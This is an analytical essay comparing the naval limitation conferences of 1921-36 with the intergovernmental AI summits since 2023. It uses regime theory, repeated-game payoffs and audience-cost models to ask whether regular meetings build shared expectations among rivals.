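# AI summits between governments compared with the naval conferences of 1921 to 1936

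## The naval conferences of 1921 to 1936 and the AI summits since 2023

Between 1921 and 1936 the leading naval powers held four conferences to limit the size of their fleets, in Washington in 1921–22, Geneva in 1927, and London in 1930 and 1935–36. The conferences produced treaties in 1922, 1930 and 1936, but the Geneva conference ended without one. Governments have held four AI summits since November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England and in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. A fifth is due in Geneva in June 2027.

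Rivals who meet repeatedly may learn what to expect of one another. They may also discover in public how far apart they are, or do little more than record which of them is already stronger. The naval conferences can be studied from the first treaty to the departure of one of the three main members, while the AI summits are only three years old.

### Why the naval powers met in 1921

At the end of the First World War, Britain still had the largest navy, but its big ships were ageing, and the United States and Japan were building new ones quickly. President Woodrow Wilson's administration had announced plans that would have given the United States about 50 modern battleships. In 1920 the Japanese parliament approved a fleet built around eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers. Britain's naval budget for 1921 provided for four battleships and four battlecruisers, with four more battleships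 to follow a year later. All three countries had just fought on the same side, and Britain and Japan had a formal alliance.

The ships in question were capital ships, the largest and most heavily gunned warships of the day. They were either battleships or battlecruisers, which carried a battleship's guns but were usually faster and more lightly armoured. Both types were very expensive. The US Congress disliked Wilson's programme, American voters had little enthusiasm for it, and Britain was cutting its budget in a recession. Late in 1921 the new administration of Warren Harding brought nine states together in Washington. Belgium, the Netherlands, Portugal and China came because part of the agenda concerned China and the Pacific. Only five states took part in the naval treaty: the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. Harding's administration did not invite Soviet Russia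 or Germany, whose navy the Treaty of Versailles already restricted.

Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, proposed that the naval powers stop building capital ships for ten years, scrap many of those they had, and fix the relative sizes of their fleets. The last part was hard for Japan to accept because its naval doctrine called for a fleet 70% as large as the American one, and Hughes offered 60%. The head of the Japanese naval delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, took the offer because he expected Japan to lose a building race against American industry. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that he also saw that a limit on Japan would come with cuts to the American fleet that threatened it. American codebreakers were also reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so the Americans knew the lowest figure Japan would accept.

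### What the treaty of 1922 fixed and what it left open

The Washington Naval Treaty, which the five powers signed on 6 February 1922, is short but has long annexes. Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) gives the full text, much of which consists of definitions. Navies had until then weighed their ships in different ways, so the negotiators needed a common measure. They chose standard displacement, which is the weight of a ship ready for sea, with its crew, guns, ammunition and stores aboard, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Tonnage means standard displacement in tons of 2,240 pounds.

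Once the powers had a unit, they could set totals. The treaty allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. This gives a ratio of 5:5:3:1.67:1.67, usually shortened to 5:5:3 for the three largest navies. Some accounts give 1.75 for France and Italy, which does not match the tonnages.

The fleets were to reach that ratio over the years, as old ships went out of service and were replaced on a fixed timetable. The annexes name every capital ship that each power could keep. At first Britain kept 22 ships of 580,450 tons, the United States 18 ships of 500,650 tons and Japan ten ships of 301,320 tons. Some entries were negotiated individually. Japan insisted on keeping its newest battleship, the *Mutsu*, which Japanese schoolchildren had helped to fund, and in return the Americans could finish two more ships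 and the British could build two.

Other terms dealt with the ships one by one:

- No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 16 inches in calibre. Britain's *Hood*, already afloat at 41,200 tons, could stay.
- With a few named exceptions, no power could start a new capital ship until ten years after 12 November 1921, the day the conference opened.
- The treaty condemned 70 capital ships, counting some that were still only plans: 30 American, 23 British and 17 Japanese. Owners had six months from the treaty's entry into force to strip a condemned ship of its fighting equipment, and eighteen months to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target.
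- Aircraft carriers, then a new type, had their own totals, in the same 5:5:3 proportion for the three largest navies.
- The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to build no new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, which made it much harder for either Western navy to fight near Japan.

Each power also had to tell the others when it authorised a replacement ship, when it laid the keel, and how large the ship would be. The treaty provided for no inspectors, so a government that wanted to check these reports had to rely on its own naval attachés and spies.

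The large gap in the treaty concerned smaller warships. Cruisers, which were smaller than capital ships and usually faster, protected merchant shipping and scouted ahead of the main fleet. Hughes wanted to apply the same ratio to cruisers and to destroyers, the still smaller ships that escorted fleets and attacked with torpedoes. Britain, which had to guard its empire's sea routes, asked for 450,000 tons of cruisers against 300,000 for the United States and 250,000 for Japan, but the others refused. Britain also wanted to abolish submarines, while France demanded 90,000 tons of them. The powers agreed only that none of these ships could exceed 10,000 tons, and that those laid down after the treaty could not carry guns larger than 8 inches. They set no limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and navies promptly began building cruisers of the maximum permitted size.

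The treaty also legally required further meetings. Any power that thought its security had changed could call a conference, and the United States had to arrange one about eight years after the treaty took effect to consider new technology. The treaty would run until at least the end of 1936. Any power could end it for all five by giving two years' written notice, and the five had to meet within a year of that notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the last London conference opened a year later.

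| Date | Place | Who came | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November 1921 – 6 February 1922 | Washington | Nine states, five of them for the naval treaty | End the race in capital ships | Treaty of 1922 |
| 20 June – 4 August 1927 | Geneva | United States, British Empire, Japan | Limit cruisers and smaller warships | No agreement |
| 21 January – 22 April 1930 | London | The five powers of 1922 | Limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines | Treaty of 1930, with limits on these ships for the three largest navies only |
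| 9 December 1935 – 25 March 1936 | London | The same five, until Japan left in January | Replace the treaties about to expire | Treaty of 1936 between the United States, Britain and France, without ratios |

### The AI summits

The first AI summit had a narrower subject than its successors. Britain convened it to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Such models can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering medical questions. The definition also includes some narrower systems that could do harm. The governments were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

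Britain set up the first AI safety institute at about the same time. Such an institute is a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, and ministers told the UK Parliament that theirs would give the state its own capacity to do both. A tester might check whether a model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, or whether it can get round the safeguards that keep it under human control. Ministers at the second summit named both dangers and planned for their institutes to share test data and work together on testing guidelines (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Some of these institutes now cooperate through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network), which was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

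At Seoul, innovation and inclusion joined safety as goals, The Korea Times (2024) reported. Paris added energy, jobs and development. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris statement with its list of signatories. The number of signatories to the New Delhi declaration depends on the date of the count. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations just after the summit, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) later reported a total of 91 countries and organisations.

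No text requires another summit, and the series continues because each time a government offers to host. At Bletchley Park the participants wrote that they looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and at Seoul the leaders named France as the next host. The Paris statement mentioned several coming events, but not the New Delhi summit. At New Delhi the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, offered to host the 2027 summit in Geneva (Swissinfo, *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence*, 2026). *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, 2026) describes the Swiss plans. The United Arab Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit and host in 2028 (Sharjah 24, *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit*, 2026).

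| Date | Place | Who came | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | 28 countries and the EU | Agree next steps on the safety of frontier AI | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | Leaders of ten countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Three texts, which the Australian Government reprinted |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | Participants from over 100 countries | AI in the public interest, open and sustainable | Statement by 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission, in the list from the Prime Minister of Canada |
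| 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi | Participants from over 100 countries | Spread the benefits of AI | Declaration by 86 countries and two organisations in the first count, from Daily Sabah |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva | Still to come | "Bridging Innovation and Trust", the theme announced by the Swiss Federal Office of Communications | Still to come |
| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | Still to come | No theme yet | Still to come |

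Governments also discuss AI in other forums, including the G7, the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai and, since July 2026, a United Nations dialogue on AI governance. Each has its own members and texts. The UN dialogue is easy to confuse with the AI summits because it met in Geneva, where the 2027 summit will be held, and a Swiss minister used it to announce that summit's dates, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported.

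### How the two series differ

The naval powers signed treaties, whereas the AI summits have produced declarations. A treaty binds the states that ratify it by confirming their signature through their own constitutional procedures. The US Senate approved the 1922 naval treaty within two months, but the treaty came into force only on 17 August 1923, when all the powers had ratified it. A declaration is a joint text in which governments state political intentions. It is not legally binding, so it needs neither ratification nor an exit clause. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the summit. Under the 1922 treaty, no capital ship "shall" exceed 35,000 tons, while the governments at Bletchley Park resolved to cooperate and to act "as appropriate". The New Delhi text, published on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), refers to "voluntary and non-binding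 guidelines and principles".

The naval agreements also involved fewer states. In 1922, five powers owned nearly all the capital ships that mattered, so an agreement among them covered the problem. Scores of states have endorsed AI declarations, but only a few of them are home to a company that builds frontier models.

The warships also belonged to governments, which ordered and paid for them and could stop work on them by their own decision. Private companies build most frontier models, so a government must persuade or compel those companies before it can keep a promise about the models. Companies have therefore had a role in the summits that shipbuilders never had in the naval talks. At Seoul, 16 organisations made their own safety commitments. According to The Korea Times, they promised not to develop highly advanced AI beyond human control if they could not reduce the risks. *Global AI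 Summit Shows Optimism* noted that the heads of Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic came to New Delhi alongside presidents and prime ministers.

Governments also have no agreed unit for measuring AI comparable to the ton for warships. A battleship took years to build, in a yard that outsiders could watch, and its size hardly changed afterwards. The naval powers could therefore write a tonnage limit into a treaty and expect it to mean the same thing ten years later. The frontier in AI moves whenever a company releases a better model, and two models of similar size can differ greatly in capability.

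The subjects also differ. The naval treaties limited warships and, in 1922, some of the bases that served them, whereas the summit statements leave out weapons. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces the Paris statement with a note limiting the statement to civil uses of AI, in line with earlier summits.

### Shared expectations and how to recognise them

States have shared expectations when they hold common beliefs about one another's future conduct and plan on them. Suppose that in 1924 the Japanese naval staff expected the United States to start no new battleship before the end of 1931, the Americans expected the same of Japan, and both budgeted accordingly. They would have had a shared expectation, however much they disliked each other. A signature alone is not enough, because a government can sign a text and still assume that everyone else will cheat. Three signs would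 suggest that a series of meetings has produced shared expectations.

One sign is that the leading powers keep attending and signing. For navies these were the United States, Britain and Japan, and for frontier AI they are above all the United States and China. Powers that attend do not always sign. The United States sent officials to the Paris summit of 2025 but did not sign its statement.

The texts should also become specific enough for an outsider to tell whether a state has kept its word. In 1922 the powers agreed only on a maximum size for cruisers. The 1930 treaty defined a cruiser exactly, as a surface warship of more than 1,850 tons, or with a gun above 5.1 inches, that is neither a capital ship nor a carrier. It also set limits for the three largest navies. For AI, a comparable step would be to agree on a threshold of risk above which a government must act. At Seoul the ministers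 said they planned to identify such thresholds and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

The last sign is that states act on the assumption that others will comply. The evidence is in naval budgets and shipyards, or in what governments require of AI companies and what they let foreign institutes learn about the companies' models. This sign is the hardest of the three to interpret, because a state that builds no warships may trust its rivals or may have run out of money. It also matters most, because a state that holds back because it trusts another's promise stands to lose if that promise is broken.

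## The case that regular meetings build shared expectations

A government that holds back because it trusts a rival's promise needs a reason to expect the rival to keep it. Institutionalists, a school of international relations scholars, argue that future dealings provide one. If two governments know they will have to deal with each other again next year, each has something to lose by cheating now, and regular meetings can make that loss more certain. Several of the school's main texts appeared in 1982, and many of their examples come from trade and finance, where cooperation was easier to find than in armaments.

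### Regimes and single bargains

The school's central term is the regime, which *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) defines as a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures "around which actors' expectations converge" in some area of international relations. Principles are beliefs about how the world works and what is right, such as the belief, in the naval case, that a building race would leave everyone poorer and no safer. Norms are general rights and obligations, such as the obligation to stay within an agreed share. Rules specify what states must or must not do, such as the limit of 35,000 tons on a capital ship. Procedures are the usual ways of reaching joint decisions, such as the conferences.

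In Krasner's account, a regime can survive new rules, but if its principles or norms change, it becomes a different regime or disappears. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which kind of change has happened. When the five naval powers deposited their ratifications in August 1923, France declared that the ratios did not express the relative importance of the powers' maritime interests and could not extend to other types of ship. The official British text of the treaty includes this declaration (FCDO 1924). France had accepted a rule about capital ships and carriers but rejected the principle that others might read into it, so nobody could safely predict from the treaty what France would accept for cruisers or submarines.

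A regime also has to outlast a single bargain. Krasner takes from Robert Keohane, another of the school's founders, the distinction between an agreement, which may be a single deal, and a regime, which makes further deals easier. He takes a stricter condition from Robert Jervis, who studied security, that a state in a regime gives up an advantage now because it expects others to do the same later, even where nothing specifically obliges them. Jervis would not count as a regime the limits that both sides observed in the Korean War, such as not bombing each other's sanctuaries, because those limits followed from short-term interest and changed with it.

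Jervis (1982), in *Security regimes*, gave three reasons why regimes form less often in security than in economics. Many security aims are competitive by nature, mistakes are dangerous, and states have difficulty judging how much security they have or need. He still found one working example, the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers consulted one another after Napoleon's defeat in 1815. Each restrained itself because it expected the others to do the same. Jervis did not consider the relationship between the United States and the Soviet Union of his own day a security regime, because he thought their rules of conduct reflected their power and interests fairly directly.

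The political scientist Dan Lindley notes that scholars still argue over basic questions even about the Concert of Europe, including whether it promoted peace, although it has influenced thinking about bodies from the G7 to the African Union. *Territory and Commitment* (Slantchev 2005) explains the Concert without any change in what the powers wanted. The settlement divided the gains in line with military strength, so the states able to overturn it had no reason to, and those able to defend it had reason to do so. Peace between rivals who meet regularly is therefore weak evidence that the meetings kept the peace.

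Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, made a more modest claim that better suits both the naval conferences and the AI summits. He compared regimes to contracts between parties with long-term aims. States often bend or break the rules, and enforcement is rarely automatic. Regimes are still worth having because they create "stable mutual expectations" about how others will behave, along with working relationships that help the parties adapt to new situations. He acknowledged that strong states narrow the choices open to weak ones and get more of what they want. But even self-interested states may want a regime, because it makes bargaining easier and reduces uncertainty.

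The 1922 treaty is an unusually literal example of shared expectations. For each of the three largest navies, it lists year by year until 1942 the capital ships the navy could start and complete and the old ones it had to scrap. A planner in Tokyo could read that the United States was allowed to start two new ships in 1931 and two more in 1932, and that by 1942 the Americans and the British would have 15 capital ships each and Japan nine. The timetable ran six years past the earliest date the treaty could end.

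### Why the next round matters

The standard mathematical form of the institutionalist argument is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two naval powers each decide every year whether to hold back or build in secret. The numbers are the values one power places on each outcome, and the rival's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| This navy's choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
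|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Build | 5 | 1 |

In a single year, a navy that builds gets 5 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival also builds. Building is the better choice either way, so both navies build and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

Repetition can change this result. Let *w* be the weight a government gives to next year's outcome compared with this year's. It depends on the government's patience and on how likely it thinks another round is. If a government values next year's outcome at 90% of this year's and sees an 80% chance that the arrangement will last that long, *w* is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

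Suppose each side holds back until the other cheats and then builds every year from then on. Holding back is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). Cheating brings 5 once and 1 in every later year, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Holding back is at least as good when

*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The government in the example would hold back. If it came to believe there was only a 50% chance of another round, its *w* would drop to 0.45 and it would do better by cheating.

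The political scientist Robert Axelrod called this effect the shadow of the future. Axelrod (2000) gives the example of a milder strategy, Tit for Tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other side's last move. Because its punishment is milder, governments must be more patient for restraint to hold. A government facing Tit for Tat can cheat every other round, collecting 5 and 0 in turn, and with these payoffs steady restraint is the better choice only if *w* is at least about 0.67.

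The threshold also depends on how quickly a rival discovers the cheating. If a navy can build for two years before its rival notices, it collects 5 twice, and the threshold under the harsher strategy rises to the square root of 0.5, about 0.71. If discovery takes three years, the threshold is the cube root, about 0.79. The government with a *w* of 0.72 would narrowly choose to hold back in the two-year case but would cheat in the three-year case. In all these cases, a government holds back only if a payoff in the year when punishment begins is worth at least half as much to it as the same payoff today.

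*Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (Axelrod and Keohane, 1985) and *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) applied this kind of reasoning to states, which have no government above them to enforce a bargain. Oye looked for ways to lengthen "the shadow of the future", the weight that expected future dealings carry in present decisions, and considered whether states can recognise cheating and respond to it.

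The repetition does not depend on meetings, since the United States and Japan would have faced each other across the Pacific every year even if nobody had gone to Washington. But setting a date for the next conference can make another round more likely, which raises *w*. Agreed definitions and exchanged figures help a government notice a breach sooner, and a conference gives it a place to complain before it starts building ships in response.

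Meetings may also help settle what each side expects of the other, which is treated as already settled in the calculation. Even a very patient government does better by building if it is sure that its rival will always build, because its payoff is then 1 rather than 0. Two patient rivals can therefore end up in a permanent race as easily as in permanent restraint. Repetition makes restraint possible, but each side still needs a reason to believe that the other has chosen it. A promise made in front of other governments may provide that reason.

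Regular meetings do less to sustain cooperation when both sides know which round is the last. In the final year, neither side can punish cheating in a later round, so both build. Both can foresee this a year earlier, so restraint gains them nothing then either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first. Axelrod's players can develop cooperation because they do not know when the game will end. Governments rarely reason back through so many steps, but their incentive to prepare for a race grows as an agreement's expiry date approaches.

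Restraint also fails if rivals care only about being ahead. Krasner accepts that regimes are irrelevant where states try to maximise their lead over others. If two navies count only the difference between their results, mutual restraint and a mutual race both score zero, while building alone scores 5. The threshold becomes (5 − 0)/(5 − 0) = 1, which no government can reach if it is at all impatient or unsure that there will be another round. The institutionalist case therefore depends on rivals valuing the savings from restraint as well as their lead.

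A long future can even make a deal harder to reach, because it may encourage states to hold out for better terms. The political scientist James Fearon argued this in 1998, according to the reading notes in Wikisum's *Explaining cooperation under anarchy*. Japan's quarrel with Hughes over a ratio of 60% or 70% fits this argument, since the ratio would apply until at least the end of 1936.

### The meetings that the naval treaties required

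The 1922 naval treaty committed the powers to further conferences. Article XXI provided for one at any power's request and another after eight years. Article XXII let a power at war suspend most of its obligations, but required all the powers to meet again once the fighting stopped. Article XXIII provided for a conference after any power gave notice to end the treaty.

Article XXIII also eased the problem of the last round. The treaty would continue past 1936 unless some power gave notice, so nobody could be sure which year would be its last.

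The 1930 treaty was firmer about the date of the next meeting. Its Article 23 required the powers to meet in 1935 to frame a new treaty that would replace it and carry out its purposes, unless a more general agreement had made that unnecessary. But the same article said that nothing in the treaty should prejudice any power's position at that conference, so each could demand whatever it liked there. In the 1936 treaty, even the duty to meet was conditional. Britain was to consult the others in late 1940 about a 1941 conference, which they could drop if it seemed undesirable, but by then Britain was at war.

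These clauses led to fewer meetings than their wording suggests. None required the Geneva conference of 1927. The London conference of January 1930, the best naval example for the institutionalists, opened about nineteen months before the treaty required one, because the eight years in Article XXI ran until August 1931. Governments held those two meetings because some wanted limits on smaller warships. Only the conference of December 1935 met when it was due under the treaties, and Japan had already given notice by then. The clauses may still have steadied expectations in quieter years, since a government that felt threatened knew it could get a hearing without first threatening to leave.

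### AI summits that depend on volunteers

Governments have no comparable duty to hold AI summits, and each volunteer host chooses the theme and guest list. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* describes the resulting shift in theme from "safety" to "action" to "impact". The gaps between summits have also grown. Six and a half months passed between Bletchley Park and Seoul, almost nine between Seoul and Paris, and twelve between Paris and New Delhi. Sixteen will separate New Delhi from Geneva in 2027.

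Some early supporters of the AI summits expected faster progress. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) wrote that summits every six to twelve months would coordinate the testing of frontier models. He thought that cooperation through the summits and the Network could gradually grow into an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He argued that the existing structures would create pressure to close loopholes and stop free-riding. This is the most hopeful version of the institutionalist argument. The summits have become less frequent since he wrote.

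A long gap between summits matters more when the technology moves fast. Henry de Zoete, who had led the British government's work on AI, including the Bletchley Park summit, argued after Paris that governments could not wait twelve months. He wrote in AIGI's *Spring Newsletter* that new models now came out every quarter instead of every year. At that rate, about five sets of models will appear between New Delhi and Geneva 2027. If a government waited for the next summit to raise a concern about current models, those models would already have been replaced.

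### Proposals to make the AI series last

De Zoete was also one of 30 authors of the most detailed plan for the series. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, wrote it under the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford. Their number included Chinese academics and staff of Google DeepMind, and not all of them endorsed every recommendation. They judged the first two summits successful, though de Zoete had helped to organise both. They worried that later hosts would lack Britain's expertise or its interest in frontier AI, and proposed several changes:

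- One track of each summit would deal only with the most advanced AI. Its likely members were 15 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union, with leading companies perhaps as observers. A second track, with a wider guest list and an agenda set by the host, would cover AI in the public interest.
- Countries in the first track would bid to host, regions would take turns, and members would choose each host two years ahead. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together as a "troika".
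- A small permanent staff would stay on from one summit to the next.
- Summits would be annual, with technical and ministerial meetings in between to check progress on earlier promises.

In the repeated game, choosing hosts early makes another round more likely, and meetings between summits shorten the time before others notice a broken promise. The political drawback is that hosts put money and prestige into a summit partly because they can shape it. Velasco and colleagues admit that too many rules could deter hosts, and they consider the participants' commitment more important than any particular design. Most summit secretariats belong to organisations that states founded by agreement, but for the AI summits the organisation would have to grow out of the meetings.

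GovAI, another research group, published *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* a month before the Paris summit. In it, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues wrote that securing the future of the summit series was perhaps the most important goal for Paris, and they too wanted a regular timetable and earlier selection of hosts. They suggested that each summit have two hosts, a leading AI state and another country, because reserving the role for countries with frontier companies would exclude almost every country. They also asked for more follow-up, and argued that securing existing promises might matter more than strengthening them, because asking for too much too quickly could drive participants away.

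One promising case comes from the Seoul summit, where companies agreed to publish their safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit. A conference in November 2024 gave them a chance to report on progress. The next summit had become a deadline, as institutionalists would predict. But the promise came from companies, so it is only indirect evidence of what governments expect from one another.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, July 2026) reviewed the progress of the Oxford plan. It found that more countries were taking part, but hosts still set the agenda and the secretariat was still improvised. It repeated the call for two tracks, a lasting secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings. Governments have nevertheless adopted some of the plan's practices without adopting its rules. The series now has hosts through 2028, and the United Arab Emirates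 will co-chair the summit before its own, much as a troika would require.

### Whether repetition is enough

Informal bodies can last. Velasco and colleagues drew several of their models from the G7 and the G20, which rotate their hosts and have no permanent secretariat. Duncan Snidal, a political scientist who co-wrote the 2025 plan, studies informal organisations such as the G20 as a distinct form of international governance. The survival of the G7 and G20 suggests that a series of summits can last without clauses like Article XXI. It is weaker evidence that regular meetings build shared expectations among rivals, especially in the case of the G7, whose members are close partners.

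Arms control is a harder test of whether regular meetings build shared expectations. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how the parties could check on one another. In the most closely supervised group, an independent body verifies what states report. In the next, states report on themselves and nobody checks the reports. Below that, parties can raise concerns but have no binding procedure for settling them. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

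By this scale the 1922 naval treaty belongs in the second group, since each power reported its own new ships and no inspector visited the yards. AI declarations are not arms control agreements, but the summits come closest to the third group, where states can do little more than talk. The Uppsala researchers counted types of agreement and did not compare how well states kept them, so their figures cannot show whether regular meetings work. The figures do weaken the assumption that consultation will turn into inspection if states are patient. The researchers link the most durable verification to adversaries who had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it.

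They also describe talks on cluster munitions that benefited from an end date. A group of states frustrated by vetoes in an existing forum began these talks separately in 2007. They agreed on the goal in advance, gave themselves two years, allowed voting and included civil society groups. The resulting convention gained 111 signatories, though not the United States, Russia or China. A last round can evidently help while states are still bargaining, even if it does harm once they have duties to keep. The AI summits have so far produced no binding duties and have no deadline for agreeing on any.

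The most serious objection to the institutionalists is that governments can meet for years and only repeat themselves. Simmons, in a review of theories about regimes, warned that a pattern of behaviour alone does not show that a regime exists. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* similarly complained in March 2026 that no framework tracks what becomes of commitments between one summit and the next, so they risk becoming performative. A year earlier, Velasco and colleagues had warned that without enough preparation and support the meetings could become "repetitive, substanceless".

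In the repeated game, vague promises do damage by delaying the discovery of cheating. If discovery takes ten rounds, the threshold for *w* rises to about 0.93, and it approaches 1 as the delay grows. If a promise is so vague that nobody can tell whether a government has broken it, cheating is never discovered, and no number of further meetings will make up for that. A resolution to act "as appropriate" is almost that vague.

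Institutionalists can reply that a loose first text may persuade rivals to attend, and that working relationships have to come before exact rules. This is a fair defence of a three-year-old series of summits, but only if later texts become more exact. The naval powers took eight years, including one failed conference, to agree on exact rules for cruisers.

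## The case that meetings expose rivalry or merely record it

Some sceptics think the conferences in those eight years made the rivalry worse, because governments had to state their demands in public and then blamed one another when the talks failed. Others think the conferences changed little, because relative power and domestic politics had settled most of the outcome before the delegates arrived. Some writers argue both, although a meeting cannot deepen a rivalry if it merely records it.

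### How public demands become hard to drop

The idea that meetings harden positions draws on a model of international crises in Fearon (1994), *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. In this model, leaders choose at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers an audience cost, the political damage at home from making a public threat or demand and then dropping it. Audience costs rise as the confrontation goes on.

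Fearon was writing about crises that might end in war, so applying the model to an arms conference is an analogy. But conference delegates also state figures that newspapers report and opponents at home remember. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each government values mutual restraint at 3 and a building race at 1. Japan has publicly demanded a ratio of 70%, the United States has publicly refused to go above 60%, and a mediator suggests 65%. If a government loses *c* in standing at home by accepting, the compromise is worth 3 − *c* to it. If *c* is above 2 for either government, it prefers the race and the talks fail, even though both might have accepted 65% in private a month earlier.

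In Fearon's model, once a crisis has begun, military strength that everyone can see has no direct effect on who backs down, because both sides took it into account before they started. The outcome depends on which leader would suffer more politically at home for retreating. If that prospect deters leaders from making empty demands, a government that persists in a demand probably means it. A public confrontation can therefore show the two sides how far apart they are, which is unwelcome news but may stop them from blundering into a war.

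Winston Churchill made a similar complaint from experience. In a 1932 speech quoted in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), he said that disarmament talks had fixed the attention of leading men on the competitive side of armaments and on technical questions they would never otherwise have heard of. He thought this had made nations more suspicious and brought war nearer. Dodge finds the same pattern in the talks between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Germany kept them going partly to gain time until its fleet was strong enough, and demanded political concessions in return for any naval agreement. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) expects more dialogue with China and Russia to reveal further disagreements, although he still favours regular communication.

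Snyder and Borghard (2011) give the best reply in *The Cost of Empty Threats*. They looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough to back out of them. The public cared more about a policy's results than about whether leaders did what they said, and they found no case in which a public that favoured a soft line punished a leader for an empty threat. Where a retreat did hurt a leader, the public had wanted a hard line from the start, so anger at the broken word is hard to separate from anger at the policy.

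At the Washington conference, Japan's naval leaders called the 70% ratio "absolutely mandatory", but they told Katō Tomosaburō in the same message that the conference had to succeed and that they would accept less. Katō could also point to the freeze on American and British bases in the Pacific, so he had room to concede, as Snyder and Borghard would expect. Yet on the day Japan accepted 60%, another senior officer, Katō Kanji, was in tears, shouting that war with America had begun (Costlow 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference*). He would probably have hated 60% even if nobody had asked for 70%.

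Publicity can also make a proposal harder to refuse. Hughes announced his at the opening session and named the ships he wanted to scrap. In his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, the historian Ernest May writes that the proposal was instantly popular and left the admirals at the conference powerless. A government that rejected it would have had to explain to taxpayers why it wanted more battleships during a recession. The effect of publicity therefore depends on what the public wants, and in 1921 much of the public wanted lower spending.

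### What a government learns from a failed meeting

A failed conference may also change what governments believe about each other. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is hostile, meaning that the rival intends to build whatever anyone else does. Otherwise the rival is friendly and would honour a fair deal. Suppose too that talks fail 80% of the time with a hostile rival but only 30% of the time with a friendly one. All these numbers are illustrative. After a failure, the government should put the chance that its rival is hostile at

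(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.45 ≈ 53%

One bad meeting has raised the rival's hostility from a moderate worry to a probability. But if the organisers prepared so badly that talks would fail 60% of the time even with a friendly rival, the failure is much weaker evidence of the rival's intentions.

| Preparation | Failure rate with a friendly rival | Belief that the rival is hostile, after failure | Belief that the rival is hostile, after success |
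|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30% | 53% | 11% |
| Bad | 60% | 36% | 18% |

Successful talks reduce suspicion enough to balance the increase after failed ones. With good preparation, talks fail 45% of the time. Suspicion rises to 53% after a failure and falls to 11% after a success, and the average, weighted by how often each occurs, is the original 30%. A government that reads the evidence correctly therefore cannot expect a meeting to make it more suspicious on average.

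Meetings raise suspicion on average only if governments misread them. Suppose a government believes that badly prepared talks were well prepared. After a failure, its suspicion rises to 53% when it should rise only to 36%. Badly prepared talks fail 66% of the time in this example, so the government's suspicion averages about 39% after a meeting, up from 30% before. Governments seldom know how well the other side prepared, and they have political reasons to blame a failure on the other side's bad faith.

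A single failed meeting can also be enough to make a government start building warships, if it does so once it thinks its rival is more likely hostile than not. The new ships then give the rival its own reason for suspicion. Under the same assumptions, a second failure would raise the estimated probability that the rival is hostile from 53% to 75%, while a success would lower it to 25%, slightly below its level before the first meeting. Institutionalists can therefore answer that the remedy for a failed meeting is a better prepared one, provided that the governments still want to hold it.

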